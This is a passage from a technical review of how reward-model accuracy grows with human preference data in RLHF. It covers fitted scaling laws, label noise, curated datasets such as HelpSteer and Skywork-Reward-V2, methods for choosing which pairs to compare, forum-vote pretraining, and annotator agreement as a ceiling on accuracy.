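The square-root law is much closer to the log-linear curve than to the power law. A developer planning one or two more doublings of the data would make nearly the same forecast with the square-root law as with the log-linear curve. The two lead to very different decisions only for a developer who is considering hundreds of times more data.

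### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues fitted several curves to the results of ten versions of each proxy, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square-root law accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the gold reward (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm had an R² of 0.990, which was not a statistically significant difference. The data clearly ruled out faster growth, since a curve rising with the square root of M had an R² of 0.803 and a straight line had an R² of 0.571.

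Even with perfect data, R² could hardly distinguish the first two curves over this range. If ten evenly spaced results lay exactly on the square-root law, a plain logarithm would still fit them with an R² of about 0.998. The high R² therefore strongly supports roughly logarithmic growth but only weakly supports the square root.

The close fit also suggests that a threshold like Gao and colleagues' is unlikely here. About three of the ten versions of the smallest proxy had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the reward had been flat up to that point and then followed the law, the R² would have been about 0.96. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues started from much older models, many of them far smaller.

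The two larger proxies provide better evidence for the square root, which fit the results for both better than the plain logarithm by a statistically significant margin. When the team replaced best-of-N selection with exponential tilting, the R² for the proxy with 4 billion parameters was 0.970 with the square root and 0.963 with the logarithm. Exponential tilting gives every response a weight that grows with its proxy score and serves as an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

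However, the square-root law fits the largest proxy less well than the smallest. If the largest proxy's results followed the law, one of the other fits, a curve rising with the square root of M, should have an R² of about 0.8. Its R² is only 0.72, which suggests that the largest proxy's gains shrink faster than the law predicts. This would be consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that larger reward models gain less from each doubling of human comparisons.

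A small p could produce the same effect. The theoretical limit depends on p, but the fitted curves leave it out. If only 1% of responses were relevant to a given prompt, doubling 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit about 40% less than doubling 600 would, instead of 28% less. The experiment didn't measure p, so it can't show whether a small p caused the effect.

The significance tests also can't measure how much the results would vary between training runs, because the ten versions of each proxy appear to be snapshots from a single run. A second run with different random seeds might produce a curve that bends more or less.

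### Noisy simulated labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment for the two smaller proxies with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. The gold model's scores set the probability of each label, so the closer the two scores were, the more likely the label was to be wrong. In total, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones.

This is a lot of noise. Two simulated annotators who independently labeled the same pairs in this way would agree 55% to 66% of the time, depending on how the errors were spread across pairs. That is at or below the lower end of the range Coste and colleagues cite for agreement between people.

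The reward still grew roughly logarithmically, but the fits were looser and no longer favored the square-root law. With best-of-N selection, the square-root law had an R² of 0.951 for the smallest proxy, against 0.954 for a plain logarithm. For the proxy with 1.7 billion parameters, the square-root law fit better, at 0.963 against 0.957. With exponential tilting, the difference between the two curves was not significant for either proxy. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts the same law for noisy labels only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

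Human disagreement may not average out the way simulated errors do. The simulated errors are independent departures from a single standard, so more comparisons gradually reveal that standard. People also disagree because they want different things. If half the labelers prefer short answers and the other half prefer detailed ones, more comparisons will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it.

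## Small careful datasets and large filtered ones

Random labeling errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a developer can also reduce the errors directly by having several people judge each comparison or by discarding doubtful labels. NVIDIA did this with datasets of roughly 10,000 to 40,000 items, and Skywork AI filtered a pool of 40 million. Both trained better reward models than earlier teams had with larger or unfiltered datasets. More reliable labels explain some of the improvement, but the choice of prompts and responses seems to matter at least as much.

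### What a wrong label costs

Suppose people prefer the more detailed of two answers in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model has to learn this tendency. Count a label as +1 if the labeler chose the detailed answer and −1 otherwise. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If random mistakes flip a share e of the labels, the average shrinks to

(1 − e) × 0.2 − e × 0.2 = (1 − 2e) × 0.2

With e = 0.2, the average falls from 0.2 to 0.12. The labels vary about as much as before, so the standard error of the average is still roughly 1/√n for n labels. Because the signal is 0.6 times as large, measuring it with the same relative precision requires a standard error 0.6 times as large. That takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − 2e)².

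| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, relative to error-free ones | Equivalent doublings | Points of accuracy, at 1.1 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 25 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% is worth as much as having 78% more labels, but having several people label each comparison is an inefficient way to do it. If three labelers each make mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, so one comparison with three labels is worth about 1.7 comparisons with one label each. Using the same three labels on separate comparisons would give 3. There is also no reason to discard a comparison on which the labelers split two to one, because the majority is still right 80% of the time, as often as a single labeler.

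All this assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every label. Real mistakes are more common when the two responses are close in quality, so dropping certain comparisons can help. Lasting differences in people's tastes also limit how accurate a reward model can be.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by flipping 30% of the training labels in each of their four datasets. Their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, and they call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That measure overstates robustness, because a model that fell from 70% accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, would still keep 71% of its accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data had the worst result, keeping 78.9%. If it started at 70% accuracy, it ended at 55% and lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

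By the calculation above, flipping 30% of the labels should do as much damage as discarding 84% of them, leaving 16%. Between 10% and 25% of Anthropic's dataset was enough to reach 95% of final accuracy, so models trained on the flipped dataset should have done about as well. They reached only 79% to 93% of final accuracy. Random flips therefore did more harm than the formula predicts, perhaps because the models partly memorized the wrong labels.

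Accuracy holds up fairly well because flipped labels mainly reduce a model's confidence. If people prefer a response with probability p and a fraction e of labels is flipped, the share of labels in its favor becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. With 30% flipped, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. The preferred response still gets more than half the labels, so a model that learned these shares exactly would rank every pair correctly.

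### Ten thousand careful ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2, two more people rated the response. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped about 10% of the samples because even those ratings were too far apart. Altogether, NVIDIA and its labeling contractor discarded about half the ratings they collected. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic because the team selected ratings that agreed.

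The researchers trained one reward model on HelpSteer2 and another on Anthropic's public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tested both on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four categories. The HelpSteer2 model scored 88.8% and the Anthropic-data model scored 73.9%. Anthropic's dataset is larger by almost four doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, the model trained on it should have scored about 4 points higher than the HelpSteer2 model, but it scored about 15 points lower.

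The lead did not extend to ordinary chat, where one response is good and the other bad. The model trained on Anthropic's data did slightly better there, scoring 94.4% against 91.3%. On difficult chat, where both responses are fairly good, it scored 54.6% against 80.3%.

This result did not come from careful labeling alone. Newer and stronger language models wrote most of the HelpSteer2 responses, and most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The team also combined the five predicted ratings into one score, using the weights that did best on RewardBench itself. For a larger reward model, this raised the score by about 1 point compared with using the helpfulness rating alone.

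### Dropping and weighting doubtful labels

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about filtering because it kept the prompts and responses the same. The annotators had also compared the two responses to each prompt, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept the three closest judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where these spanned more than 2 points. For example, if the judgments were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so they would drop the pair. They also dropped 22% of the remaining pairs because the average judgment rounded to zero. That left 7,118 comparisons.

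The reward model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7% on RewardBench. When the researchers left in the pairs with strong disagreement, the score fell to 92.7%. When they also averaged all the judgments instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3%. At the usual 1.1 points per doubling, the extra pairs should have added almost 0.2 points. Even noisy pairs would have helped a little if errors were purely random, so the drop suggests that the errors were concentrated in the pairs the filter removed.

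The differences are small, though. A score near 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and Wang and colleagues reported whichever of several saved versions of each model scored highest on RewardBench.

They did not train a model with the near-zero pairs left in, so the value of dropping them is unknown. But they did test a gentler way of using preference strength, which keeps every remaining comparison and gives the weak ones less influence:

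loss = −m·log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" comparison counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. This weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, and from 92.7% to 93.7% for reward models first trained to predict the helpfulness ratings.

Meta's margin loss, which uses the same information, gave no improvement in the first case and a 0.3-point improvement in the second. One likely reason is that a margin can penalize correct predictions. If the labeler marked a response as much better and the model scores it 1 point higher, the loss is 2.13 with a margin of 3 and 0.94 with weighting. Weighting also reduces the influence of "slightly better" labels, which are the most likely to be wrong.

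Selecting comparisons by how much the two responses differ worked less well. Shen and colleagues used a small language model to measure the similarity of the responses in each pair, then trained reward models only on dissimilar pairs. The smallest reward model, with 350 million parameters, was often more accurate than when it was trained on a random sample of the same size. Accuracy hardly changed for models with a billion or more parameters.

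### Four times as many careful comparisons

NVIDIA's next dataset shows how much more of the same care can add. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 comparisons, again with three to five annotators each and similar rules for dropping pairs. More than 6,400 people took part, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. The team trained reward models on different parts of the collection and on other datasets, always starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors, and JudgeBench whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones:

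| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, science part | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork's 2024 dataset | About 80,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

(The counts for the HelpSteer datasets include near-ties, which the team left out of training.)

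The Skywork dataset, which combines human and machine labels from several sources, is almost nine times as large as HelpSteer2-Preference, but the reward model trained on it scored about 4 points lower on both tests. That supports the case for careful labels. But HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many careful labels as HelpSteer2-Preference, and training on all of them added only 1.2 points on one test and 0.3 on the other. Training on just the science part of HelpSteer3, an eighth of its comparisons, matched the results from the whole collection.

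The reward model trained on the multilingual part did best on RM-Bench, mainly because it was less influenced by length. When Wang and colleagues replaced a short wrong answer with a longer wrong answer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Adding the English comparisons to the multilingual ones restored some of the preference for length. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to such a result unless the comparisons also train models to the same standard.

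A better RM-Bench score did not produce a better assistant, either. Training with the English reward model raised a policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests with responses graded by a language model, from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with the multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8. Each policy was trained on prompts from its reward model's dataset, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

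### Filtering 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead uses 40 million comparisons, most of them with machine-written responses, from more than 40 public sources. It relies on a small number of human judgments to decide which labels to trust.

In the first stage, annotators checked the labels on a small set of pairs, using search engines and AI assistants where necessary. Language models labeled a larger set, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels and tested it on the human-verified pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Language models labeled these too, using similar human-verified pairs as examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, this stage had covered roughly a million pairs.

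The second stage used no further human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They then kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with that model and with either the first reward model or the language-model judges. The two stages kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

The table shows the average benchmark score during the first stage, for reward models trained on all the pairs collected up to each point:

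| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The smaller, filtered dataset improved the score by 8 points, more than three times as much as the unfiltered data. Reversing the labels on rejected pairs added another 4 points by the end, which means many of these pairs were informative but mislabeled. In an early version of the second stage, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced no improvement over the team's initial reward model.

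The researchers report that humans verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset. The true number may be much lower, because they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000, or less than 0.5% of the dataset.

The rising curve therefore doesn't measure the value of additional human comparisons, because language models judged almost all of the added data. Part of what the reward model learned came from those language models. Voting together, they averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, and the main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8.

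The result does show that a modest number of human labels can be very useful for checking other labels. Filtering gained 8 points with human-verified examples and 3.2 without them. The quality of the human work also mattered. In a separate test, the same annotators filtered three similar batches of pairs. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had written guidance on what a good response to each prompt should contain, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants too. Reward models trained on the unfiltered batches differed by at most 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be chance but the largest probably isn't.

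### Better labels or a more similar test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public benchmarks, so a dataset could look better simply because it resembles them. Literal overlap seems to be a minor problem. HelpSteer2-Preference shared a run of seven words with RewardBench in 42 prompts, and removing those prompts lowered the score from 93.7% to 93.3%. The Skywork team removed pairs whose prompts shared 13 words in a row with a benchmark prompt, and later searched for shorter matches but found no real duplicates.

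Similar standards are harder to rule out as an explanation. On RewardBench's older test sets, which the main score leaves out, the first HelpSteer2 comparison reversed, with the model trained on Anthropic's data scoring 68.8% and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scoring 66.5%. Wang and colleagues think models trained on older datasets have an advantage there because the tests come from the same sources as those datasets.

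Scores also depend on who labeled the test pairs. In RewardBench's difficult chat category, the best HelpSteer2-Preference model came within about 2 points of a Skywork model on pairs labeled by people. It trailed by 11 to 19 points on pairs labeled by GPT-4, whose judgments also appeared in the Skywork model's training data.

In the Skywork team's comparison of public datasets, a reward model trained on about 100,000 human comparisons from Arena scored 69.4% on a test made of other Arena comparisons, while a model trained on all the public datasets combined scored 65.5%. Averaged across seven benchmarks, the Arena model scored 61.7 and the combined model 68.9. A model trained on a smaller Arena dataset of about 55,000 comparisons scored 67.1% on the Arena test and averaged 62.5 across the benchmarks. The model trained on more Arena comparisons was therefore better at predicting other Arena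 judgments but slightly worse overall. Shen and colleagues also found that results depended on the content of the comparisons. On RewardBench, training on 10,000 safety comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 comparisons from Anthropic.

HelpSteer2's advantage also disappears in the Skywork comparison, where it averaged 63.6, well below the combined data's score and 4.6 points below HelpSteer3's 68.2. The gap between the two HelpSteer datasets was much narrower in NVIDIA's experiments. This may be partly because Skywork's reward models were far smaller than NVIDIA's, and smaller models tend to gain more from additional data.

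Some evidence suggests that Skywork's improvement goes beyond benchmarks. Its main reward model agreed with people on 81.2% of a private set of comparisons, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. Policies trained with it were also better than those trained with Skywork's previous reward models. But the private test did not confirm every benchmark ranking. Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by almost 5 points on the benchmark average, but its agreement with people on the private set was 3 points lower.

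## Needing fewer human comparisons

While NVIDIA and Skywork AI tried to make their labels more reliable, other researchers have tried to get the same results from fewer human comparisons, either by asking people to compare only the most informative pairs of responses or by first training the reward model on preferences that are free to collect.

These two approaches should change the data curve in different ways. Suppose accuracy rises 1.1 points per doubling. If each well-chosen comparison is worth ten ordinary ones, a developer with D comparisons has the equivalent of 10D. That is 3.3 extra doublings, whatever D is. If the early training is instead worth a fixed 50,000 comparisons, the developer has the equivalent of D + 50,000, which makes little difference once D is large:

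| Human comparisons | Points gained if each counts as ten | Points gained from a head start worth 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 800,000 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

### Four ways to collect comparisons

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the result of a standard method that used 200,000. A reward model simulated the annotators, with random errors like those in Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiment. This reward model was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments. The team had 200,000 training prompts and asked for one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64.

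They tested four procedures, with reward models and policies of about the same size in each.

In offline training, the starting policy generates all the response pairs, and the simulator labels all of them before the team trains the reward model and then the policy. Every comparison is therefore between responses from a policy that hasn't improved yet.

Periodic training repeats this cycle every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. The latest policy generates the next set of pairs, and the team retrains both models from their starting points on all the comparisons collected so far. This resembles what Anthropic and Meta did with human labelers.

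Online training updates both the policy and the reward model after every batch. The current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two picked at random. After training on the new labels, the reward model scores all 16 responses, so the policy can also learn from pairs that the simulator never compared.

Earlier versions of online training collapsed after some number of batches. The team prevented this by adding a small constant to the signal that controls how strongly training favors a response. The signal was originally the predicted probability that the response beats its rival, minus 0.5, so a response with an 80% chance of winning got +0.3 and its rival got −0.3. Adding 0.05, for example, changes these to +0.35 and −0.25, so training pushes the policy toward good responses slightly harder than away from bad ones.

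The fourth procedure, information-directed exploration, also trains online but chooses more carefully which two of the 16 responses to compare. The team added 100 small scoring networks to the reward model. Each combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the comparisons, so the networks' scores tend to be similar for familiar kinds of responses and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Every network predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs, and the simulator labels the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most across the networks.

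Choosing pairs with high variance differs from choosing close calls. If all 100 networks give each response a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the label would be random and teach the model little. If half of them say 10% and the other half say 90%, the variance is high, and the label helps to show which half is right. One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

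### What the tenfold saving measures

Asghari and colleagues measured win rate, not reward-model accuracy. Their win rate is the simulator's average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. It can't be converted into points of accuracy per doubling, because a policy can improve through better policy training as well as a more accurate reward model.

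Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the saving. The paper shows the win rates only as curves, so it is hard to say how large that part is. Offline training is a weak baseline for a large developer that already collects comparisons in rounds.

The same simulator labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so exploiting its mistakes would raise the win rate even if the responses were no better.

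### The forecast of a thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would match, with 1 million comparisons, what offline training would achieve with 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n comparisons, a is the number of comparisons at which w equals 50%, and b sets how quickly w rises. Each doubling of n shrinks the share of losses, 1 − w, by the same factor.

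The forecast depends mainly on the ratio between the two methods' values of b. The new method goes from 20,000 comparisons to 1 million, a 50-fold increase, while offline training goes from 200,000 to 1 billion, a 5,000-fold increase. For these increases to produce the same improvement, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method, because 50^2.2 is roughly 5,000. If the ratio were 1.8, 1 million comparisons with the new method would match only about 230 million with offline training. If it were 1, they would match 10 million, so the new method would still need a tenth as many comparisons.

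The team had to estimate this ratio from runs with at most 200,000 training prompts. One million comparisons is five times that number. One billion is 5,000 times that number, which is more than 12 doublings, while Llama 2's whole data curve covered only eight.

The formula also doesn't cap the win rate below 100%. A 100% win rate would require the simulator to give the trained policy's response a 100% chance of being better on every prompt. If the starting policy already gives the best possible answer to 10% of the prompts, the trained policy can at best tie on those. Since a tie counts as half a win, its win rate can't exceed 95%.

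Even if the forecast is right, a thousandfold saving in comparisons may correspond to a modest improvement in win rate. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so if offline training gains half a point of win rate per doubling in that range, the new method's advantage at 1 million comparisons would be about 5 points. The same advantage corresponds to a larger saving when the offline curve is flatter.

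### Whether chosen pairs improve the reward model

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers kept the policy fixed, so its results show the effect of choosing the pairs more directly. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small Gemini model write 100 responses to each prompt and tested several rules for choosing two to compare. The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which randomly draws two versions of the reward model from those consistent with the data and picks the response each one scores highest. It needed far fewer comparisons than random choice to reach high win rates.

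Choosing the pair with the most varied predictions performed worse in that experiment. The researchers suggest that this rule can waste labels on responses already known to be poor. The 2026 method uses the same rule but works better, possibly because the policy keeps improving and produces fewer poor responses.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested these rules on reward-model accuracy. They collected responses from 30 open models to the prompts in UltraFeedback, used each rule to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language model label the pairs. They then trained a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested it on *RewardBench 2*, where guessing gives about 25%:

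| Rule for choosing the pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 58.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 51.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 62.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair scored within 2 points of random choice, a difference the researchers treat as noise. Double Thompson sampling was more than 5 points worse than random. It tends to select two strong responses, which helps find the best response but produces comparisons that are hard to learn from. The last rule picks pairs where one response could be much better than the other, given the reward model's uncertainty. Its 6-point advantage fits Meta's decision to drop comparisons between responses of similar quality when training the reward model for Llama 3.

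That advantage may be smaller on ordinary human comparisons, many of which are between responses of similar quality. On the prompts from Skywork's 2024 dataset, Skywork's own pairs also produced better reward models than the rule did.

The number of comparisons needed also fell less for reward models than for policies. A reward model trained on about 40,000 pairs chosen by these rules matched one trained on the full set of roughly 60,000 pairs chosen without them, a reduction of one third. With direct preference optimization, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the rules produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. A tenfold reduction measured by win rate, like Google DeepMind's, could therefore correspond to a much smaller one measured by reward-model accuracy.

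Choosing pairs doesn't always help policies, either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined direct preference optimization with a rule that selects prompts on which the policy is unsure and pairs with a large estimated difference in quality. For policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, this rule barely improved win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of labeling and training took about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model from occasional collapses in general ability. The team tested only one rule. They also trained the policy without a separate reward model, which may matter because Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results without one.

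A rule for choosing which responses to compare can also repeatedly select uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1, and B and C each have a reward of 0. An existing algorithm favors responses whose rewards are uncertain relative to A, so it favors B and C. But it draws both responses in a comparison from the policy it has just updated, so it keeps comparing B with C and learns nothing about how either compares with A.

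They prove that the algorithm can stay stuck for a time that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When that ratio is 10, the algorithm has at least a 16% chance of making no real progress for about 11,000 comparisons. They solve this by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one. They prove that this works in a simplified setting without prompts, but real language models may behave differently.

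All of these methods still need labels, which in practice would come from people. A label on a well-chosen pair can improve a reward model more than a label on a random pair. How much more depends on the rule for choosing pairs, and no experiment described here has measured the difference with human annotators.

### A head start from forum votes

The other approach uses preferences people have already expressed for their own reasons. On sites such as StackExchange, readers vote on answers, so any two answers to the same question with different vote totals make a comparison without a paid labeler. Askell and colleagues trained reward models on such pairs before fine-tuning them on smaller datasets, a method they call preference model pretraining. This pretraining helped more when they fine-tuned on 500 pairs than on 5,000, and mainly for models with more than about a billion parameters.

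Anthropic's 2022 reward models all had this extra stage, which may have made their accuracy rise less as human comparisons were added. If the stage was worth 50,000 comparisons, as in the earlier example, doubling the human data from 80,000 to 160,000 comparisons would raise accuracy only 69% as much as it would without the stage.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba used the method at a much larger scale, training models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs based on forum votes. With more pairs, models of every size became better at detecting flawed answers, and the largest became consistently better at recognizing correct ones in subjects such as mathematics and coding. But more pairs alone did not keep improving the models' predictions of subjective preferences, as measured by their loss on tests that included Arena votes and NVIDIA's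 HelpSteer2 ratings of chatbot responses.

This may be partly because forum training gradually makes a model less dependent on length. Early in training, one model was 82% accurate on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% accurate where they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose. Some test raters favor longer answers, so a model that stops relying on length can do worse on their comparisons. However, even when the team controlled for length and formatting, loss on the subjective tests did not improve with more training.

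The forum votes were more useful as a starting point. The team fine-tuned models with and without this head start on three other datasets and tested them on 18 sets of comparisons, including one of Arena votes:

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Average gain from the head start, 7-billion model (points) | Average gain, 72-billion model (points) | Arena accuracy of the 72-billion model, without and with the head start (%) |
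|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 64.8 and 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 65.1 and 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, a large public collection | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 68.1 and 68.9 |

For the larger model, the benefit of the head start from forum votes shrank from 3.3 points to 0.3 as the dataset grew, roughly as expected from a fixed head start. On the Arena test, 7,000 pairs with the head start gave better results than 100,000 without it, but worse results than 800,000 without it. Forum votes therefore improve the results from a small human dataset, but they also reduce the gain from adding more comparisons. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised Arena accuracy by 3.4 points without the head start and only about 2.2 with it.

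This evidence has two weaknesses. The smaller model gained as much from the head start with 800,000 pairs as with 100,000. The datasets also differ in more than size, since a language model labeled UltraFeedback while trained annotators rated HelpSteer2. Fine-tuning on random subsets of one human dataset would have tested the effect of size more directly.

Training a reward model on forum votes first can still help when a company has its own preference data. The team trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one of which had already been trained on forum votes, and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with the forum-based reward model scored higher on all eight benchmarks, by 1 to 8 points on the five internal ones. The paper doesn't give the size of the internal dataset, so this result can't be placed on the curve.

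### Reward models from unlabeled text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, replaced human judgments, including forum votes, with comparisons made from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut each passage in two and trained the reward model to score the true continuation higher than continuations from other passages. A batch of 32 passages provides 992 such comparisons. The whole training run used only 11 million tokens of text.

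A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained at most 7.7 points overall on *RewardBench 2*, with gains of 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. But it started only slightly above guessing, and its overall score reached only 36.2%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.0%, but it had already been trained to follow instructions, so its score can't be attributed entirely to web text.

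As with human comparisons, the choice of pairs mattered. The gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8 when the team cut passages only at the ends of sentences. They think cutting anywhere kept more neighboring passages from the same document in a batch, which made the wrong continuations more plausible and harder to reject.

Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen reward model to train a small Llama policy on mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, close to the 43.9% it reached with a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million filtered pairs. But the policy still reached 39.9% when the same Qwen model had an untrained scoring layer, so training on web text accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point gain.

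This method teaches a model which text belongs together, which helps it reject irrelevant or incoherent responses. It doesn't directly teach the model which of two sensible answers a person would prefer. Fan and colleagues present it as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback, not to replace it. They did not fine-tune their reward models on human comparisons afterwards, so it is unknown how many human labels the method could save, or whether the saving would shrink as the human dataset grows.

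## Disagreement among annotators and the accuracy ceiling

Well-chosen pairs and forum votes can reduce the number of human comparisons a developer needs, but no reward model can reliably predict choices on which people disagree. If accuracy levels off as comparisons are added, the model may have stopped learning, or the remaining errors may come from labels nobody could predict. A developer would respond to the first problem with a larger model or different data, and to the second with more careful labeling. Published agreement rates suggest that the accuracy ceiling is higher than researchers often assume, and that the best-studied reward models had not reached it.

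### How often people agree

In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues had researchers and labelers judge the same pairs of summaries from an early model. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The standard errors were 4 and 2 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, but on only 66.9% of comparisons between summaries of news articles.

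The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time, even though OpenAI had not screened them. Anthropic's lower figure of about 63% measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues chose the crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations, not for their agreement with anyone.

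Agreement also depends on the responses being compared. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest ones. When both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning, two labelers agreed 60.4% of the time, with a standard error of almost 6 points. The accuracy ceiling therefore probably falls as a policy improves.

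Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes rather than differences in taste. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. People also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

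### Why the ceiling is higher than the agreement rate

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. A person who predicts someone else's choice by making their own adds their own inconsistency to the other person's, while a model can avoid this by picking the more popular response every time.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. A model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time.

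The same reasoning gives limits for a whole test set. For each comparison, let c be the share of people who prefer the more popular response, which is at least one half. The best possible model is right with probability c, so the ceiling C is the average of c over all comparisons. Two people agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², and the agreement rate a is the average of this probability over all comparisons.

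The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate, because

c − [c² + (1 − c)²] = (2c − 1)(1 − c)

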